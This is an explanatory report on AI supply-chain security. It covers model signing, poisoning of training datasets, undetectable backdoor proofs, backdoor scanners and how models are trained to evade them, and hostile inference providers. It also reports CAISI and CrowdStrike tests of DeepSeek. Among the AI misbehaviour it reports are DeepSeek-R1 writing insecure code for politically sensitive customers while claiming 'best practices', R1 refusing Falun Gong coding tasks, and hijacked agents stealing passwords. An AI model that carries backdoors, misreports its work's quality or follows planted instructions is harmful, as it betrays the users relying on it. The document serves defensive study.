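A hash shows whether two files are the same, but not who made them. A digital signature adds this information. The author creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them.

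A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows how people can check a signature without being able to forge one:

1. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. The private key is 7.
2. The author calculates the file's hash, which in this example is 5.
3. To sign it, the author raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
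4. A downloader raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the file's hash.

If someone has changed the file and its hash is now 8, the last step still gives 5, so the downloader knows something is wrong. An attacker could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are far harder to factor.

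A large model often consists of dozens of files. The signing software calculates a hash for each file and signs the full list of hashes, so if an attacker replaces even one file, its hash will no longer match the signed list.

The downloader still has to know that the public key belongs to the author. A key on the model's download page proves little, because an intruder could replace it along with the model. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, solves this by linking signatures to an existing account. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the downloader specifies whose signature to expect and which login service should have confirmed that person's identity. The author logs in to sign, and the software creates a private key valid for only a few minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. An attacker could still steal the author's account.

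Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. New entries go at the end, and the log's operator regularly publishes a hash of the whole log. If the operator deleted or changed an old entry, the new hashes would no longer be consistent with those other people had saved. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) presents this openness as a benefit of signing, alongside the detection of altered files.

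### An attacker swaps one file

Suppose an attacker breaks into a repository and replaces the weights of an imaginary model, Heron, with a version that contains a backdoor. A hospital then downloads Heron.

Checking the file against a hash from Heron's download page does not protect the hospital, because the attacker has put the altered file's hash there. The hospital finds that the hashes match and installs the backdoor. A hash from the developer's own website would have revealed the swap, unless the attacker had broken in there too.

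Suppose Heron's developer signs the model with a private key that was never stored on the repository, and the hospital already has the public key. If the attacker leaves the old signature in place, it won't match the altered file. If the attacker signs the file with a different key, the hospital's software will reject that signature. Either way, the hospital discovers the swap before it runs the model.

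The attacker might still succeed by deleting the signature, if the hospital accepts unsigned files, or by offering an old version of Heron that has a known flaw but still carries the developer's valid signature. The hospital can prevent both attacks by refusing unsigned models and requesting an exact version.

If the attacker steals the developer's private key, neither the hash nor the signature can reveal tampering, because the attacker can sign the altered weights and publish a new hash that matches them. The agent in the July break-in forged identity passes in much the same way once it had the key that signed them. Signatures therefore give little protection when a repository stores its authors' signing keys, since one break-in could expose both the models and the keys.

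A public log can reveal that a key has been stolen, though it cannot stop the attacker from using it. If the hospital accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to add the false signature to it. The developer can then notice a signature that it did not make, warn its users and cancel the key. This works only if the developer watches the log, and even then the hospital may have installed the altered model before the warning arrives.

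### How far signing had spread by 2026

The standards for signing models are recent. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source software security, released a common specification in June 2025. OpenSSF's tool can sign models of any size and format with Sigstore, certificates or an ordinary key pair. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved further guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September 2025 and published it in March 2026.

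Some large hosts have started using these tools. According to HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, Nvidia is adopting it for its model catalogue. OpenSSF has published a case study about Google and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, and encourages other hosts to adopt similar practices. Hugging Face lets authors sign their uploads but does not require them to.

No public count shows how many models had signatures in 2026. Signing is probably still uncommon, since the known adopters are few and most reports about them come from organisations that promote it. Checking signatures is probably rarer still. Almost all the projects that Hinds and Kammel analysed were open to silent substitution, and a developer who has not specified a version is unlikely to have set up a signature check. An author can sign a model in minutes, but the signature protects only those downloaders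 whose software checks it and refuses the file when the check fails.

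## Poisoned datasets and models with hidden behaviour

A developer signs a model after training, so a valid signature covers whatever the model has learned, including anything harmful. An honest developer can unknowingly train on data that an attacker has altered, then sign the model and upload it to a secure repository. Every hash will match, but the model may still misbehave when someone types a trigger phrase.

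### Poisoning, backdoors and ordinary faults

Poisoning means deliberately changing the training data. It is a common way to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour in the trained model that only a specific trigger activates. Poisoning can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. A malicious developer can build a backdoor directly into the weights without changing the data.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some also learned a backdoor, which made them agree with the wrong answer whenever the prompt began with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". Researchers describe such models with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the bad behaviour, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean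 accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It stayed at about 88% in Khilar's models, so an owner who tested them without the trigger would not have noticed the backdoor.

Ordinary errors are accidental. A model that names Quito as the capital of Peru may have learned badly. Bias is a consistent tilt, such as lower credit scores for people from one district, and usually comes from unrepresentative data. Testers can find both by trying enough ordinary cases. A backdoor is much harder to find this way because nobody has a reason to type the trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers, and many triggers are longer.

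Testing cannot show whether a flaw in a model is a backdoor, which someone intended, or an accident. For example, testers have reported flaws in Chinese models that appear only when a prompt contains certain words. Either a planted backdoor or a quirk of training could cause this.

*Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic or writing style rather than a fixed phrase. These are harder to set off by chance or to find by searching for strange words.

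### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million, each with a caption. Storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems, so users download them from the original websites. They receive whatever is at each address that day, which may differ from what the dataset's makers saw.

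Website owners lease their domain names, and when a lease runs out, anyone can take over the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

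The attacker cannot change the captions, so they have to look for lapsed domains whose captions suit their purpose. Carlini and colleagues found suitable domains for up to $1,000 and simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In another test, the attack made a safety filter block a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Both attacks poisoned the model without a backdoor, since neither used a trigger.

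The researchers also bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Its operators publish a full copy of the English edition twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit stays in the copy if the copying program reaches the page before they remove it. The program went through articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied.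 These estimates assume that Wikipedia would not have blocked the accounts involved, so a real attack would probably have reached far fewer articles.

### Defences since 2023

A dataset's makers can protect users from changed pictures by publishing a hash of each original. The download program then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six of the datasets included hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

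Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has shrunk to save space. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who rejected every mismatch would have discarded about 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless.

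For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the edits that editors eventually reverse, they undo about half within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The delay would not stop subtle changes that look correct to a human editor.

None of these measures helps if the data was already poisoned when the dataset's makers collected it. This is a serious problem for the huge collections of web text used to train language models, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. How much their size protects them depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs.

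### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would have to write more poisoned text for larger models, because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

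The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

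Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size.

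The poisoned share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

1. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.
2. The model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens.
3. 420,000 divided by 260 billion is about 0.0000016, or 0.00016%. That is one token in every 620,000.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. One likely explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text.

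Souly and colleagues also found in two other settings that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the first, they continued training an existing model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The result held in this second setting even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

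### What 250 documents would not necessarily achieve

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as the main training ended. Gibberish is a nuisance, but users would recognise it as useless. A more dangerous backdoor might make a coding assistant add a security hole only when it works on one company's software. The model would have to learn both to recognise the company and to write convincing but flawed code. Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor this complicated, and creating one might take far more than 250 documents.

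The 72 models also did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove the backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Earlier studies disagree on whether backdoors survive later training. The Llama backdoor was more serious, but an attacker would need access to the developer's fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the public web.

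Another gap is that the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. The pattern held across a twentyfold range of sizes, so it is reasonable to expect it to hold for somewhat larger models, but nobody has shown that it holds for the largest. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the filters that developers use to remove junk text, and pages of random tokens would be easy to spot.

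The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a large dataset does not protect a model simply by diluting the poisoned data, though it is only weak evidence that a stranger with 250 web pages could take control of a commercial model.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

A company hired to train a model controls the whole training process, while someone who poisons web pages has little control over it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a company can plant a backdoor that its customer has no practical way to detect.

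In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

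"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be a classifier from honest training and h′ one from the firm's dishonest procedure. A detector D examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector satisfies

|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

where n measures the size of the secret key and ε(n) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other such fraction. The detector therefore raises the alarm almost exactly as often for honest classifiers as for dishonest ones. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed.

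The paper has two main results, which differ in what the detector can see.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector sees | Only the answers to inputs it submits | All the weights and training data |
| Which classifiers it covers | Any classifier | Simple networks trained by a method called random Fourier features |
| What it assumes | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve |

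Most cryptographers believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either. The team also gave a similar white-box construction for another simple type of network, based on a different assumption.

The black-box backdoor uses a digital signature. The firm adds a small check to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check reverses the decision. With the toy signature scheme described earlier, an application whose other details hash to 5 would trigger the backdoor if the loan amount ended in 14. With a real scheme, the bank could test applications for centuries without hitting a valid signature by chance. Even if the bank found the check, it could not work out an input that would trigger the backdoor. But finding the check would show that something was wrong, so this backdoor is undetectable only to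 a bank that can't inspect the weights.

In the white-box version, the firm runs the agreed training method on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The altered numbers look like ordinary random numbers but contain a hidden pattern, and adding the secret key to an application reverses the decision. This backdoor is less secure for the firm, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

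### How far the theorem reaches language models

The white-box theorem covers networks that have a single hidden layer (one stage of calculation between input and output) and give a yes-or-no answer. Language models have dozens of layers and produce text. The proof does not show that the backdoor would survive further training, although Goldwasser and colleagues did show how to make the signature-based backdoor survive it.

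*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks and proposed a version for language models. The paper assumes that the developer obfuscates the finished model, rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. The language-model version also requires a way to hide a message inside natural-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical". Developers do not obfuscate ordinary open-weight models in this way, so the result does not show that a model on Hugging Face could contain such a backdoor.

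Khilar lists newer proofs for image-recognition networks and for one class of deep networks in which even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail. All of these proofs assume that the adversary constructs the weights. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples is more limited, because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. The attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn, and an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model can learn.

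The theorems matter most when the developer is the adversary, because an outsider who poisons a few web pages cannot choose the weights or the random numbers.

Customers can reduce the risk from a backdoor even if they can't detect it. They could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the firm followed the agreed method, although producing that proof takes much more work than the training itself. They could also add random noise to each input to disrupt the tiny changes that trigger the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

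### Searching for backdoors in open-weight models

Many attackers will hide their backdoors less carefully than the theorems show is possible, and researchers have made progress against simpler backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's detection rates. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to compare search methods in *ToxScreen* (2026). Khilar tried to read triggers directly from the weights.

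| Method | What the tester needs | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The weights and a harmful behaviour to look for | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | No overall rate; other tokens often scored highly |
| Weight reading by Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction; 2 of 6 before |

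The results are not directly comparable, because each team used different models and backdoors.

Microsoft's scanner works because language models memorise some of their training data. A poisoned model often produces pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the special markers that normally begin a conversation. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from this text. It then checks whether a phrase draws an unusual amount of the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which words affect the next one) and whether it makes the output suddenly predictable. The scanner need not find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

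Detecting 88% without a false alarm is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. As with scanners for malicious files, even a 1% rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms across Hugging Face.

### Which backdoors the searches miss

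Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In a harder test, the trigger made six models write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

Backdoors triggered by a topic are harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will reveal its poisoned data, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner, but a scanner cannot examine a trigger that never appears in its samples.

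Hughes and colleagues used models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In their token search, they tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. They had added the actual trigger to the list, but a real tester could not be sure it was there. The result of 14 in 28 is therefore probably too optimistic, especially for long triggers.

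The search also turned up many jailbreaks, which are phrases that get around a model's safeguards without a backdoor. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was not informative. More sophisticated programs that built prompts step by step found only jailbreaks. The team could rule out most of these false leads by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse.

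Some of the models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The trigger was any mention of him rather than a special word, so a tester who did not suspect he was the target would have had little chance of finding the backdoor. But broad triggers can be easier to find by accident. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests.

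Khilar's method looks for backdoors in a fine-tuned model without running it. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference affects each token. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the scores with those from clean fine-tuned models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens.

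Khilar then attacked the method by training backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the traces it detects. The method failed on every model trained this way, and the backdoor worked as well as before. An attacker can do something similar with any published scanner by testing a poisoned model privately and uploading it only once it passes.

None of Khilar's models had more than about half a billion weights, and methods that read weights may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

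### Catching a backdoor when it activates

A user who cannot find the trigger may still be able to detect when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes small programs that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In controlled tests, these programs detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale, even though some were trained on examples without the trigger. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can monitor it this way, but customers of an inference provider usually can't see the model's internal activity. The tests used backdoors built by researchers, and an attacker who expected such monitoring might be able to train a model to evade it.

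Removing a backdoor is difficult too. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that Anthropic planted in experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a newer form of training that does not require knowing the trigger, but it found no method that guarantees a model has no backdoor. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside secure development, testing before release and monitoring during use.

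## Using a model that an adversary made or runs

Suppose an American bank wants to use a Chinese model, such as one of DeepSeek's, to answer customers' questions and help its programmers write code. No scanner can guarantee that the model has no hidden behaviour, so the bank should care who trained it. The bank should also care who runs it, because whoever runs it can read the bank's questions and control the answers. Discussions of "Chinese AI" often mix up these two concerns, which call for different precautions.

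### Four combinations

| Who made the model | Who runs it | Example | Main risks for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted developer | The bank or a trusted provider | Meta's Llama on the bank's own computers | Ordinary errors, and break-ins at an honest host |
| Trusted developer | Adversary | Llama through a provider that a hostile state can compel | The provider reads the bank's data, alters answers or swaps the model |
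| Adversary | The bank or a trusted provider | DeepSeek's weights on the bank's own computers | Behaviour built into the weights, and any code that comes with them |
| Adversary | Adversary | DeepSeek's own app or online service | Exposed data, altered answers and built-in behaviour, all at once |

Because the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to act, the bank can treat the company as an adversary even without evidence that it has attacked a customer. A Chinese bank might be wary of an American provider for the same reason.

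### What a hostile provider can record and change

An inference provider can keep every question it receives, along with any attached documents, the answer, the time and the name of the account. Its records on the bank would include customers' complaints and balances as well as the bank's source code. From several months of logs, the provider could also work out which security flaws the bank was fixing or which companies it planned to lend to. The bank could not check whether the provider had kept a promise to delete everything.

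CyberScoop reported that in April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives described DeepSeek's website and app as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The committee pointed to the company's data collection and its ties to Chinese state infrastructure. These are good reasons to keep confidential data off the service, since Chinese intelligence could obtain it, but they don't show that it has obtained any.

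A provider also knows which account sent each request, so it can treat one customer differently. The easiest way is a hidden prompt, an instruction that the provider adds to what users write without showing them. Many providers use hidden prompts for harmless purposes, such as setting a polite tone. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking providers, lists them among the things a customer cannot see. A hostile provider could use one to tell the model to include a subtle flaw in its code, and add it only to requests from the bank's programmers. Anyone who tested the service from another account would get normal answers. The bank's best defence would be to review the code it receives.

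### Why providers swap models

A provider can also answer with a different model from the one the customer chose, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing a Llama model with 405 billion weights with one that has 70 billion. At two bytes per weight, the larger model needs 810 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one 140, so the smaller one runs on far fewer chips. The provider can instead quantise the larger model, which means storing each weight less precisely. At one byte per weight, it needs only 405 gigabytes. *FlashProve-Next* adds other ways to save, such as skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off part of a long document or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

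A provider may swap models innocently, for example by redirecting requests to another version when its machines are overloaded. Even then, the swap matters to a bank that has spent months testing and approving one model, because the test results may not apply to the replacement.

### Tests that detect a swap

Customers can look for signs that a provider has swapped the model by comparing the provider's answers with those of a copy they trust. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's weights.

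Bruckner's own test relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, one Qwen model answered 42 all 30 times, while a Llama model favoured 53. The test asks ten such questions in four languages, many times each, and records how often each answer appears. It then measures the distance between the provider's answers and the trusted copy's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

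JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of the two sources' answers that are x, and M(x) is their average. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sources have no answer in common. If the trusted copy always answers "heads" to a coin flip and the provider's model does so half the time, the distance is about 0.31.

Bruckner collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. Two batches of answers from the same model typically differed by 0.14, and batches from different models by 0.46. The test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal. A shorter version with 240 one-word questions had an error rate of about 9.5% and cost a few cents at most.

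Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Ten pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. This is suspicious but does not prove cheating. GPT-4 differed by 0.39 between OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's cloud, an official seller. Bruckner notes that updated weights or developer-approved quantisation could cause such gaps.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. The team found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models on three of the services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, the model that two services sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4, a much smaller Chinese model.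 When the team tried its detection method on services it had set up itself, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of swaps.

Saving money does not explain all 11 mismatches. One service's "GPT-5-mini" looked like the full GPT-5, which costs more. The largest drop in quality occurred without a mismatch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the test identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Something else may have been wrong, and a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what the operators intended.

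Customers can check a provider more easily when the model is open-weight, because they can run a reference copy themselves. *DiFR* (2025) checked about 500,000 tokens from each of several providers of a small Llama model this way. The providers' scores for difference from the reference varied widely, but a high score could come from heavy quantisation or just from a different prompt format. Quantisation can also be hard to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier almost perfectly separated quantised copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from the original, but did no better than guessing on a model with 8 billion.

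### How a provider can evade the tests

A provider can swap in a different model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, a customer who sends 200 test questions gets about 20 answers from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) found that other tests had no power to detect this once they allowed for the settings that honest providers use. Its own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An honest change of settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute produces a few that stand out.

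Providers can also try to recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner's questions are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary requests and a tester can keep rewording them.

These tests work best against a provider that cheats many customers to save money. A hostile provider might serve the genuine model but alter one answer in a million. A test with 240 questions would have about a 0.02% chance of including an altered answer, and even then that one answer would not stand out statistically.

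*FlashProve-Next* proposes a stronger check. The provider commits in advance to particular weights, hidden prompts and settings, then supplies mathematical evidence that each answer came from them, apart from deviations below a published limit. This would expose a secret prompt aimed at the bank, but a hostile provider could refuse to cooperate. The check also would not stop the provider from keeping the bank's questions.

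### Running an adversary's model at home

If the bank downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers, it can keep its customers' questions in-house. DeepSeek can't log them, add a hidden prompt or swap the model. The bank can also keep using the version it tested, even if DeepSeek later changes its terms or stops offering the model.

Malicious code that comes with the weights could still send data out of the building, so the bank should use safetensors files and standard software and keep the machine off the internet.

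The model's behaviour is harder to deal with, because the weights are the same wherever they run. They may contain a backdoor, or just make the model unreliable or easy to trick. The risk is greater if the bank uses the model as an agent that can send email or move money, because an agent that misbehaves could leak data through the access the bank gave it.

The bank could also pay an American provider to run DeepSeek's weights. This keeps the data away from DeepSeek, but the American provider can read it. The bank also again has to trust that the provider is running the right model.

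### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. In September 2025, it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

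The test most relevant to the bank measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages and other material from strangers that an agent reads. For example, a customer's message might contain a line telling the bank's agent to forward other customers' details. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

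When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to a bank that offers a public chatbot than to one whose own staff use the model.

In a third test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test's 190 questions were about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS, and these topics would rarely come up in a conversation about mortgages.

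The evaluation had a political purpose. It carried out part of President Trump's plan for American leadership in AI, and his commerce secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to treat its framing with caution, but the gaps it found on hijacking and jailbreaks are too large to dismiss as framing.

The results also apply to models from 2025. In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a private software engineering test that CAISI built, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. According to NIST, CAISI later found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

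Agents running on American models can be hijacked too. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against agents running on 13 leading models, and NIST reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The bank should therefore limit what its agent can do, whichever country the model comes from.

None of CAISI's results show that DeepSeek deliberately made its models easy to hijack. Models from a company that spent less effort on safety training would probably get similar scores. The political answers are more likely to be deliberate, because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But a model that follows this rule is not necessarily designed to harm its users.

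### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

The security company CrowdStrike looked for a more specific problem. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for people and places that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers ran the downloaded weights directly, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. The experiment had four steps:

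1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas, such as databases and encryption.
2. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", including one version with no description. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks themselves.
3. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.
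4. Another AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified insecure code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of R1's answers had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is about 43% of the original rate.

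The model gave 250 answers for each description, so the Tibet figure means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 without a description. Among 120 descriptions, chance alone could produce one or two gaps that large. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance is less likely to explain several related results. The AI judge's errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, unless the political words affected the judge too.

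In one example that closely resembles the bank's situation, the researchers asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt didn't mention the customer. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled user data insecurely and produced code that wasn't valid. Its answer still included the claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

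R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost never refused. In some cases it wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Because CrowdStrike used only the raw weights, the refusals must come from the model itself, so a bank that ran R1 on its own computers would get them too.

### What the study says about intent

A model that writes worse code when a prompt contains certain words behaves much like a model with a backdoor, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the government's political line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this also affected its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The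 security publication Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models, and notes CrowdStrike's point that other models may have their own trigger words.

CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, and its experiment could not distinguish an accident from sabotage. The size of the effect is some evidence against sabotage. Someone who wanted to harm Tibetan organisations would probably aim for more than 8 extra flawed answers in 100, and would be unlikely to choose a model that already makes serious mistakes in 19% of ordinary cases. But a cautious saboteur might prefer a small effect because it looks accidental.

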